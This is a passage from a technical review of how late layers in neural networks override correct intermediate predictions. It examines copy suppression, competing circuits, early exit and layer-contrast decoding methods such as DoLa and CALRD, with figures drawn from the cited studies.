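Other late components lower the logits of particular words. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last layer. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

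When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. The head lowers the model's average loss, so it is useful overall, but it also suppresses copied words that are correct.

The researchers saw this in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the next word should be "John". Several heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence, and the suppressing heads then make it less likely, but not by enough to override it as the top prediction. Researchers who looked only at such sentences might have concluded that the suppressing heads exist to promote wrong answers.

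McDougall and colleagues suggested three reasons why training might produce such heads. The heads might reduce overconfidence, undo crude copying by earlier layers, or offset a tendency to repeat the current word in models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

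Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed similar heads through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same kind of sentence, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, and checked whether the model preferred the correct name, "Mary", or the repeated name, "John". All three models got worse at this early in training. After 2,000 steps, the smallest preferred the correct name only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were improving.

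At that point, some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. In the smallest model, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and the model was recovering.

The researchers then put the suppressor's weights from the end of training into the early model. In the smallest model, the margin of the correct name rose from −0.75 to +0.85. Across the three models, the change in weights closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final margins.

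This order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to undo crude copying. But Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first, and they found the detailed pattern only in these three models and this task. The head in their experiment suppresses a wrong name, so it corrects errors. It would override a correct answer only if the copied word were right and the suppression were strong enough to remove that word's lead.

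Copy suppression could be tested as the cause of an override by comparing prompts that mention the correct answer with prompts that don't. If it is the cause, later layers should keep the correct answer when the prompt doesn't mention it. Copy suppression is unlikely to explain many errors on questions like those of Ruscio and Thompson, where a model has to recall an author or a city that the question doesn't name.

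### Competing circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. An override might result from two circuits competing to answer the same question, with one reaching the right answer and the other a wrong one. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of such competition in models that write out long solutions step by step. They looked inside the models at the individual tokens where the first mistakes typically occur, such as where a model recalls the wrong name from a list of actions.

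Researchers found two kinds of attention head in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model. Processing heads, mostly in early and middle layers, prepare information for an answer. Answer-writing heads, mainly in layers 20 to 26, add the answer to the residual stream. Right and wrong predictions shared six of their ten most important answer-writing heads, but their most important processing heads were almost entirely different, apart from a few basic heads that both needed.

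Zeroing a single harmful attention head raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on one set of errors. Three of the four heads with this effect were in the first layer. The improvement also appeared on new examples, and most of the model's correct predictions stayed correct.

Li and colleagues turned this into a method that switches off heads that are likely causing errors whenever the model's confidence in a token is low. A small separate model selects the heads. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks. It includes a version in which the researchers gave the method the locations of the errors.

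| Model | Normal | Automatic correction | Correction with known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The choice of head matters, because trying a different token when the model is unsure doesn't explain the gains. As a control, the researchers deleted the model's first choice and sampled another. This helped only slightly on one task and did much worse than the original model on two others.

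These experiments are good evidence that particular heads cause some of the errors, but the errors may not be overrides. Under the logit lens, the right and wrong tokens both enter the top ten only when the answer-writing heads become active, and the wrong one is ahead on average. If the harmful heads have already had their effect in the first layer, the right answer may never lead, and stopping before the late layers wouldn't produce it.

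The study suggests that the harmful heads follow local patterns, such as repeating something nearby, that help on shorter problems and fail on longer ones. This would be another behavior that helps on average, but here it interferes with the calculation long before the model reaches an answer.

### The role of post-training

Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This post-training might teach the late layers to replace what the model originally predicted. If so, overrides should be rare or absent in base models, which have not had post-training.

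Overrides don't require post-training, though post-training may change how often they happen. Halawi and colleagues found that late layers reduced accuracy in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, both base models, when the prompt contained false demonstrations. Leela also overrides correct answers, and it has no post-training stage.

Comparisons of base and tuned models show no consistent effect. Datta and colleagues found that late layers widened the gap between the chosen letter count and the correct one in both kinds of model, at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. Instruction tuning mainly changed the default answer. Many tuned models alternated between "1" and "2", but accuracy was still only about 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

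In the experiment with John and Mary, tuning slightly reduced the gap between the best probe and the model's own average accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B, from 34 to 32 percentage points. The gap fell from 24 to 12 in Llama-3.2-1B but rose from 4 to 20 in Gemma-4 E4B. Lu, Wang and Huang also report preliminary evidence that in tuned models, the output step can decode the answer only about ten layers later than a probe can. This delay leaves fewer layers in which the answer could become the top prediction and then be overridden.

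Post-training seems to leave much of a model's mechanism for handling facts unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to map which layers and tokens matter when a model judges a factual statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The entropy neurons were also largely the same in both versions, so they don't explain why tuned and base models differ in confidence.

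However, vectors copied from a tuned model into its base model often failed, while those copied the other way almost always worked. Tuning evidently added something new, and the late layers could now use the same facts differently even though the maps are similar. A researcher could test this by giving both versions the same prompts and counting the overrides in each, using a lens that reproduces each model's real output.

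### Attention or MLP?

The proposed causes differ in where the override should happen and in whether the correct answer has to lead first.

| Proposed cause | Where to look | Does the correct answer lead first? | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that pays on average | Late layers, probably MLPs | Yes, if the prior acts late | Change how often the familiar answer is right in training |
| No reward for early answers | No particular component | Sometimes | Add a loss at the middle layers |
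| Cancellation by the next layer | Mainly MLPs, first two-thirds of the network | Briefly | Scale one layer's contribution and track the margin after the next |
| Entropy neurons | Last MLP | Yes, and it keeps the lead | Hold the normalisation factor fixed |
| Copy suppression | Attention heads, middle to late layers | Yes, if earlier layers copied it | Remove the answer from the prompt |
| Competing circuits | Attention heads, early to middle layers | Not necessarily | Remove a harmful head and see where the lead changes |
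| Post-training | No particular component | Yes | Give the base model the same prompts |

Only attention moves information between tokens, so an error caused by a misleading prompt must involve attention somewhere, as with GPT-J's false induction heads. An MLP can apply a tendency learned in training without any new information from the prompt. This may be why Datta and colleagues traced nearly all of the late change in LLaMA-3.2-3B to the last MLP.

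The division isn't strict, though. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention contributed slightly more than its MLP on the same counting task. A prior could also act through attention, by making a head attend less to an unusual detail. When an MLP lowers the correct answer's score, it may be responding to something an attention head just added.

Experiments on factual questions don't give a clear answer either. Ruscio and Thompson copied the outputs of the late MLPs from a prompt that worked into one that failed. In all eight main models, this restored clearly more answers than copying outputs from a different question. Copying late attention outputs had a clear advantage over the same control in only two. But the samples were small, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't prove that MLPs matter more than attention.

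A stricter comparison would require small networks whose training data the researcher controls. The researcher could train several on the same task, vary how often the familiar answer is right from 60% to 99%, and add a loss at the middle layers in half of them. In the example with 100 indistinguishable inputs, the late change needed to reach the best log-odds would grow from 1.4 to 5.6 over that range. If the late layers of the trained networks changed the margin by about the same amount at every frequency, a prior would be a poor explanation. If the change did grow, the researcher could remove the late attention parts and MLPs in turn to find which of them had learned it.

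## Does stopping at an earlier layer recover the lost answers?

Engineers already save time with early exit, in which a network gives its answer from a middle layer and skips the rest. This could also recover correct answers that the late layers would override, but only if the stopping rule distinguishes them from wrong answers that those layers would correct.

### A rule for stopping

A typical rule goes through the layers in order:

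1. Decode the current layer to get a probability for every possible answer.
2. Take the highest of these probabilities as the layer's confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches a fixed threshold, give that layer's leading answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, run the next layer. If no layer reaches the threshold, give the final layer's answer.

A 24-layer network might have exits after layers 10, 15 and 20. If the rule is to stop at the first exit where confidence reaches 0.8, and the confidences are 0.35, 0.62 and 0.85, the network stops after layer 20 and skips the last four. Other rules measure confidence by the gap between the two highest probabilities, or by entropy. None of these methods uses the correct answer, so they work only as well as confidence predicts accuracy.

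Some researchers train the exits together with the network by adding a loss at each one. This makes the middle layers better at answering, but it also changes the network, so an improvement over the original may come from the training rather than from stopping early. Others leave the network unchanged and decode its middle layers with a logit lens, a tuned lens or a small classifier. This tests more fairly whether the original network's lost answers can be recovered, although these tools can decode a layer incorrectly.

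### The oracle's advantage

Suppose the final layer gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. A middle layer gets 700 right, including 50 that the final layer gets wrong.

| | Right at the output | Wrong at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the middle layer | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong at the middle layer | 150 | 150 |

Always stopping at the middle layer recovers the 50 overridden answers but loses 150 corrections, so the score falls to 700. An oracle exit, which uses the correct answers to choose where to stop, gets 850 right by stopping early on the 50 and running the full network on the 150.

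A practical rule has to manage without the answers. Its effect on accuracy depends on only 200 of the 1,000 questions:

change in correct answers = overridden answers it stops on − corrected answers it stops on

If the rule stops early on 40% of each group, it recovers 20 of the 50 answers and loses 60 of the 150. To break even, it has to stop at three times the rate on the 50 questions as on the 150. A rule that stops on 30 of the 50 and 15 of the 150 would get 815 right, a gain of 15, which is 30% of the oracle's gain.

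An oracle that chooses among many layers gains partly from lucky guesses. No practical rule could identify these guesses, so none could achieve the oracle's full gain.

### Image classifiers

Kaya and colleagues tested early exit as a remedy for overthinking in their image classifiers. One of these networks, VGG-16, sorted small pictures into 200 classes. The full network was right 58.6% of the time, while an oracle choosing among its output and those of the six internal classifiers would have been right 75% of the time. The table shows the results of early exit without an oracle, in percent.

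| | Original network kept unchanged | Network trained together with its exits |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, all layers | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Best internal classifier on its own | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| Exits using at most 75% of the computation | 58.5 | 63.1 |
| Exits with the most accurate threshold | 60.4 | 63.4 |

With the original network unchanged, the best threshold gained 1.8 points, about a ninth of the oracle's 16-point gain. This slightly overstates what is achievable in practice, because finding the most accurate threshold requires the correct labels. For the row with limited computation, the researchers set the threshold using unlabelled pictures, and the exits saved time without improving accuracy.

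The network trained with its exits scored almost five points higher than the original. Its best internal classifier alone reached 63.1%, and choosing when to stop added only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the training.

The exits recovered so little because the network had low confidence in the correct answers that later layers overrode. These answers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct ones. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many wrong predictions.

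Early exit worked much better against a deliberate attack. Kaya and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 that labelled almost any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such pictures, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. Stopping once a classifier's confidence reached 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%. The overrides had a single cause that took effect in the later layers, and the earlier classifiers evidently gave the right answer with high confidence.

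Confidence can also be too high. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) show an image model that stops at layer 5 on a plain picture of a snake and mislabels it with confidence above 0.75. They base the decision to stop on measured accuracy instead. For each layer, they sort held-out pictures into 50 groups by confidence and record how often the layer is right in each group. The network then stops on a new picture only if its group's accuracy reaches a chosen target. If the target is 71% and a layer is right on only 65% of the pictures where its confidence is around 0.9, the network doesn't stop at that layer for those pictures.

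Mofakhami and colleagues trained their networks with the exits built in and tested them on pictures from 100 classes. A small network with four layers scored 71.81% while using 2.1 layers on average. An exit that always gives the final layer's answer scored 71.64%. They attribute the 0.17-point difference to recovering correct answers that later layers would have overridden, but it is smaller than the 0.3-point spread between training runs. A larger network with eight layers scored 73.97% with exits and 74.85% without them.

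The paper calls the exit that scored 71.64% an oracle, but this exit compares each middle layer's answer with the final layer's answer, not the correct one. It stops as soon as the two match, so it can never be more accurate than the full network. Scoring slightly higher than this exit is therefore not evidence that a method comes close to an oracle exit in the sense used here.

The clear benefit in this study is speed. With exits, the larger network scored 73.06% using no more computation than the small network, which scored 71.24% when run in full. The held-out pictures had labels, but the rule did not use the test pictures' labels.

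### Language models

In newer language models, even the savings in time may be small. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated how many layers a model could skip if it knew its final prediction in advance. For every token, they ran all layers, decoded each layer's output with the logit lens, and used the prediction of the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final layer's. They looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 points. The table shows the results on 100 questions from MMLU and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

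| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Accuracy fell or stayed the same in every case. In most of the newer models, almost no layers could be skipped, although GPT-OSS-20B, one of the most recent, allowed the most skipping. The researchers also found that middle layers resemble the output less as pretraining goes on, and even less after instruction tuning.

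We can learn little about lost answers from these results, because the method stops only where a layer already resembles the output. If a middle layer has the right answer and the output has a different one, the method will usually continue past the right answer and return the wrong one. The plain logit lens may also understate what the middle layers could contribute. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines the layers skipped with the similarity to the final output, Llama-3-8B got 0.46, while a version trained for early exit got 0.54.

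A trained lens lets a model stop early far more often, but the answers can be much worse. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) kept several models unchanged and trained a lens to predict their final token from a middle layer. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, which together had 90% of the probability. Kaplan then chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable.

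By this standard, Qwen2.5-1.5B could produce 96% of the tokens in its solutions to arithmetic problems using only half of its layers. Yet on a separate set of 60 such problems, three models each solved all 60 when they ran in full but only 10 to 28 with early exit. The standard allows one early token in ten to be unacceptable, or about five in a solution of 50 tokens. A single wrong digit can make the result wrong, and a wrong digit can also pass the test.

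The full models made no mistakes on the problems in this experiment, so they had no lost answers to recover. Early exit could save time, but it could not improve accuracy and might lower it.

The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. Kaplan's calibration gave 0.30 for arithmetic and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese, where only 7.6% of tokens could stop halfway. A single threshold that is safe for all text has to be as strict as the most demanding kind requires.

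### Bad examples in the context

Early exit should help more when the context is false, because late layers then have something harmful to add. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its score by about 10 points when the labels were false and lowered it by 1.5 when they were correct. Stopping there on every prompt therefore raises the average score only if more than about one prompt in eight has false labels.

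*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for deciding on early exit separately for each prompt. The researchers tested it on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Two of the models had extra training for early exit. The researchers decoded the middle layers of all four with each model's own output step.

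Their rule differs from the typical one in two ways. It allows exits only from layer 16 on, because earlier layers are often confident and wrong. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers again without the demonstrations instead of using its final answer.

The prompts also avoid a weakness of the GPT-J experiment, where a model could reasonably treat the false labels as a code. Here, the instructions define the code. For example, if they assign "river" to world news and "stone" to sports, demonstrations that swap the two words contradict an explicit instruction.

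To choose the threshold, Wynn and colleagues compare the rule's answer to each labelled example with the model's answer when it sees no demonstrations:

harm = error with demonstrations and early exit − error without demonstrations

The harm is 1 if the demonstrations turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if they turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The user sets a limit on the average harm, such as 0.05. A statistical test then selects a threshold that keeps the average below that limit with high probability on new prompts drawn from the same mix.

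Suppose that half of 100 prompts have false demonstrations and half have correct ones. If the model loses 12 right answers on the first half and gains 10 on the second, the average harm is 0.02, which is within the limit. But the average harm on the 50 prompts with false demonstrations is 0.24. The researchers point out that the guarantee applies only to the average over all prompts, not to this subset.

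When the demonstrations were false, early exit was more accurate than the full model on most datasets, across a wide range of thresholds. On some datasets, some of these thresholds also kept at least 95% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. On others, the user had to choose between higher accuracy with false demonstrations and more of the benefit of correct ones. The researchers set the threshold using labelled examples and did not use the answers to the test questions.

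The reported speedup of more than 50% is relative to an earlier, more cautious way of choosing the threshold, not to running the full model. The fallback also takes extra time, because by then the model has run all its layers and has to start again without the demonstrations.

### Outliers hidden among normal data

A similar problem arises in outlier detection, the task of finding unusual rows in a table of data, such as the readings of a faulty machine. In *When Less Compute Is More*, Zhou and Akoglu (2026) studied three transformers that receive mostly normal rows as context and rate how unusual each new row is. Without changing the networks, they applied the final output step to every layer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher rating than a random normal row.

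An oracle that used the test labels to choose the best layer for each dataset improved AUROC by 4.7% to 7.3% over the final layer, depending on the network. When the context contained outliers at their natural rate, the gain was 13% to 21%. The next table compares this oracle with rules that could work in practice, on 690 real datasets without added outliers.

| How the exit layer is chosen | OutFormer | ICLAD | TACTIC |
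|---|---|---|---|
| Always the final layer | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Best single layer for all datasets, chosen with test labels | 0.746 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.693 |
| Trained router | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
| Oracle for each dataset | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.796 |

Stopping at the same layer for every dataset hardly helped, even when that layer was chosen using the test labels. The entropy threshold, a standard exit rule, stopped the network after two or three layers and did worse than the full network, even though each layer had a specially trained output step.

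Zhou and Akoglu's own rule is a router, a small separate network that they trained on more than 200,000 artificial datasets. After each layer, the router estimates how likely every layer is to be the best exit. It stops once the layers computed so far hold enough of the total probability, then uses the most likely of them, which need not be the latest. Training penalised the router in proportion to how far its chosen layer fell short of the best one. This training needed labels for the artificial datasets but none for the real ones.

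The router captured 18% to 34% of the oracle's gain on these datasets, and 0% to 45% across all the real data. At least that much of the gain is not luck, but the rest may be partly luck because the oracle takes the best of ten or twelve scores for each dataset. The router usually improved accuracy, and it made the networks 1.03 to 1.77 times as fast.

The researchers plausibly suggest that late layers do harm because an outlier in the context makes similar outliers among the new rows look normal. When they planted a near-copy of an outlier in the context, its influence on the rating grew with depth and performance fell. The two changes had a correlation of 0.99 across layers. This resembles how GPT-J's false induction heads copy false labels from the context.

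The gains almost disappear when the data resemble the network's training data. On artificial datasets of the kind used to train OutFormer, the oracle raised its AUROC only from 0.975 to 0.977, and the router lowered it to 0.967. All these figures are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show how many rows a late layer changed from right to wrong.

### When stopping early pays

Early exit is most likely to improve accuracy when a known kind of bad input affects the late layers and there are some labelled examples to set the threshold. If a user knows which demonstrations are false, deleting them is simpler, so early exit is more useful when some of the context is probably bad but nobody knows which part.

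Stopping at an earlier layer is a poor general remedy for overrides. If Leela always stopped before its last layer, it would solve many of its forgotten puzzles but be a much weaker player. When a language model writes a long answer, one bad early exit can also affect every token after it.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (Bae, 2025) describes two reasons why stopping early can also make a model slower. Later tokens need stored values from every layer of the tokens before them, and a token that stops early leaves gaps. Filling these gaps with estimates often makes the text worse, while computing the missing values exactly can use up much of the time saved. Servers also process many requests together, so a token that finishes early may have to wait for the others.

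Checking the confidence also takes time, because the model has to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan estimates that in Qwen2.5-1.5B this takes about as long as running five layers. With one exit after layer 14 of 28, a token that stops there saves 14 layers, while a token that continues adds the equivalent of five, so early exit saves time only if more than 26% of tokens stop early. Even with thresholds set for each kind of text, it would slow the model down on explanations in English, where 22% of tokens stop early, and in Chinese, where 8% do. It would save the most time on arithmetic, where it ruined more than half of the answers.

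Someone who wants only accuracy can avoid these costs by running every layer and choosing among their predictions afterwards.

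## Does combining or contrasting layers recover more?

Once a network has run all its layers, decoding predictions from a few of them takes little extra computation. Researchers have used these predictions in two opposite ways. Layer ensembling adds a middle layer's prediction to the final one, which helps when the late layers make mistakes. Layer contrast subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one, which helps when the late layers supply the facts and the earlier ones hold only plausible guesses. Late layers correct some wrong answers and override some right ones, so neither condition holds for every question.

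### Turning the late layers up or down

For one candidate answer with logit z_mid at a middle layer and z_final at the output, the simplest versions are

ensemble score = (1 − w) · z_final + w · z_mid

contrast score = z_final − z_mid

where w = 0.5 gives a plain average. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3 at the middle layer and its rival has 1, but the final logits are 1 and 2. The average restores the correct answer, by 2 to 1.5. The contrast gives it −2 and the rival +1, which strengthens the override.

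Both methods rescale what the late layers contribute. If s is the factor by which a method multiplies that contribution, then

score = z_mid + s · (z_final − z_mid)

| Method | s | Correct answer | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the middle layer | 0 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Normal output | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mild contrast | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Pure contrast | late contribution only | −2 | 1 | −3 |

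Subtracting a layer where the correct answer led cannot restore that answer, because its margin at the output is already negative and subtracting a positive margin lowers it further. Contrast can restore the correct answer only if that answer trailed by more at the subtracted layer than at the output. For example, if its margin is −4 at an early layer and −1 at the output, the contrast gives −1 − (−4) = +3.

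If the middle layer is wrong and the output is right, the same numbers with the labels swapped make the average bring back the error, while the contrast keeps the right answer. Like early exit, averaging on every question therefore helps only if it restores more correct answers than it loses. Averaging is milder than early exit because a plain average changes the answer only when the middle layer's margin is larger than the output's, but this also limits what it can recover. In Kaya and colleagues' image classifiers, the correct answers that later layers overrode had low confidence, so averaging many of them with a confident output would still give the wrong answer.

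### What DoLa subtracts

The best-known contrast method comes from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones, so subtracting an early prediction favours "Olympia". For each new token, DoLa does the following:

1. It decodes every second layer within a chosen range, such as layers 16 to 30 of a 32-layer model.
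2. It picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. It scores each remaining token by ln(final probability) − ln(early probability) and applies a softmax.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions and calculates how far each lies from that average.

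Without the plausibility filter in step 3, a nonsense token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million would score ln(1,000) = 6.9, while a sensible token whose probability rises from 20% to 60% would score only 1.1. The filter also preserves easy predictions. If the top token has a probability of 95%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the top token is chosen even if its probability has barely changed since the early layer.

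The filter would not prevent the harm in the example above. The rival's final probability is 73% and the correct answer's is 27%, so both pass the filter, and the contrast favours the rival. Choosing the layer that differs most from the output could increase the harm, because the correct answer may have had its largest lead in that layer.

### Gains that didn't carry over

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, and generation took only 1% to 8% longer. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

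Part of the TruthfulQA gain came from answering more often. Without DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as truthful but not informative. DoLa reduced this to 8.2%. The model's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a flaw in the original multiple-choice scores. Chuang and colleagues had added up the contrast scores of an answer's tokens without first applying the softmax, which can favour an answer because of its length. If the average score is +0.5 per token, a ten-token answer scores 5 and a four-token answer scores 2. The flaw most affected the measure based on the probability given to all true answers.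 Correcting it lowered LLaMA-7B's result with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52, which was still a substantial gain over the 0.41 it scored without DoLa.

The table shows percent accuracy for eight of the models under the corrected scoring. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
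| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

These figures favor DoLa because the researchers report results for the settings that scored best on the test itself. The first Llama improved, as did Pythia on TruthfulQA, but otherwise the models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy.

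Da Silva and colleagues think the method fails because its assumption about layers is wrong. In the models they examined, the correct and incorrect tokens both have low probabilities in the early layers and start to rise at the same layer, so an early prediction contains little information about which one is wrong. If the early layer gave every token the same probability, subtracting its scores would change every final score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

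*PruneCD* (2025) also found that DoLa's contrast is often too weak to matter. It proposes subtracting the output of the same network with some middle layers removed. This pruned output is worse than the normal output but still informative. In principle, this could help with an override that DoLa would strengthen. If the removed layers are the ones that find the correct answer, the pruned output mainly reflects the prior, so subtracting it would weaken the prior. For example, if the final logits are 1 for the correct answer and 2 for the rival, and the pruned logits are 0 and 3, subtraction gives +1 and −1. A test on known overrides would show whether this happens in practice.

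### Using every layer

Later methods use more than two layers. *SLED* compares the final logits with those of several earlier layers, then uses an approximate gradient step to adjust the final logits slightly in the direction the comparison indicates. It covers models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, present it as a way to align a model's answers with what it already knows, without outside data or further training. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), the comparison is meant to uncover knowledge that the output doesn't fully express. This failure differs from an override because the late layers promote the answer, but too weakly.

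SLED also needs tuning. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports a search for new settings for each model, done with help from SLED's developers. The paper also describes a question that both SLED and DoLa failed, about whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. With normal decoding and with SLED, the model correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, then wrongly concluded that Blue could not compete.

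*DeLTa* (2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits from a middle layer to the last, then extends the line to an imaginary later layer. This assumes the late trend is right. If the correct answer's logit falls from 3 to 1 while its rival's rises from 1 to 2, extending both lines by the same distance gives −1 and 3, the same result as the mild contrast in the first table.

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no single direction of correction suits every question. TRACE scores a given list of candidate answers at every layer, then calculates how many independent ways their scores vary across the later half of the network:

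d = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. With only two candidates, d is always 1, because only the gap between them can change. With more candidates and a d above 1.0015, TRACE may adopt the ranking of the layer with the clearest winner. On one TruthfulQA question, Qwen3-14B ranked the correct answer first until the last layer switched to "21 years old", and TRACE restored the correct answer from layer 31. This looks like an override, but the correct answer also ranked first before the first layer, when the model had not yet processed the question.

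Across 15 models and three tests, TRACE raised accuracy by 12.3 points on average and never lowered it. Many of these gains can't come from restoring overridden answers. Two of the tests offer only two candidates per question, and there TRACE uses simpler rules. For six of the models, if the final layer's confidence is low, TRACE falls back on scores computed before the first layer. Each vector there represents only its own token, so the scores hardly depend on the question. On the two-candidate tests, this fallback is the only change TRACE makes to those six models, and it accounts for gains of 2 to 30 points. The correct answers must differ from the wrong ones in wording that a model can exploit without using the question.

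For the other nine models, TRACE either uses a blend of middle and late layers or subtracts that blend from twice the final score. It subtracts when the blend is more decisive than the output but gives less support to the output's top-scoring answer. If the blend's scores were 3 and 1 in the example above, TRACE would subtract it and strengthen the override.

The starting scores are also unusually low. On a test of summaries with two candidates each, 13 of the 15 models began below 50%. Gemma-3-4B rose from 27.4% to 59.0%, but always choosing the candidate it originally rejected would have scored 72.6%. The average gain on TruthfulQA, about 6.7 points, is better evidence. TRACE takes 2.27 times as long as normal scoring on average, and the main results don't compare it with another method that takes about as long.

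### Restoring what a picture shows

Ensembling has its most direct tests in vision-language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, studied captions that mention objects missing from the picture. Their method, DeCo, adds a middle layer to the final one:

new logits = z_final + α · p_max · z_mid

where p_max is the middle layer's highest probability and α is usually between 0.1 and 0.6. In a 32-layer model, DeCo considers layers 20 to 28 and uses the one that gives the highest probability to any of the output's plausible tokens.

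On 500 pictures, DeCo reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object from 45.0% to 37.8%, while DoLa raised it to 47.8%. DeCo's success depends on which token it chooses. In a sample where the model had named an object that wasn't in the picture and a correct token was among the plausible ones, the token with the highest probability in layers 20 to 28 was correct 61.7% of the time. The sample includes no correct outputs, so it doesn't measure how often the same choice would replace a right word with a wrong one.

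*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* finds that late layers move predictions both towards the picture and away from it, and tests a more selective method called CALRD. Each question comes with a text that contradicts the picture. In one example, the picture shows a yellow banana and the text calls it brown. The logit lens shows LLaVA-1.6 overriding the correct answer. "Yellow" ranks first around layers 19 to 21, then drops to about tenth place, and the model answers "brown".

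CALRD looks for the layer after which the prediction changes most abruptly, takes that layer's leading token, and blends the two layers:

new logits = (1 − λ) · z_final + λ · z_mid

λ = p_mid · (1 − p_final / p_mid) = p_mid − p_final

Here p_mid and p_final are that token's probabilities at the two layers, and λ is 0 if the probability rises. In the first example, the correct answer's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27, so λ is 0.61. The new logits are 2.2 for the correct answer and 1.4 for the rival.

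The method doesn't check whether the token it restores is correct. If the middle layer were equally confident in a wrong answer and the late layers corrected it, λ would again be 0.61 and CALRD would restore the error. It works well only if confident middle-layer predictions are usually right when the output drops them. The next table shows accuracy in percent on nearly 6,000 questions with a contradictory text.

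| Model | Normal | DoLa | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.6 | 32.7 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
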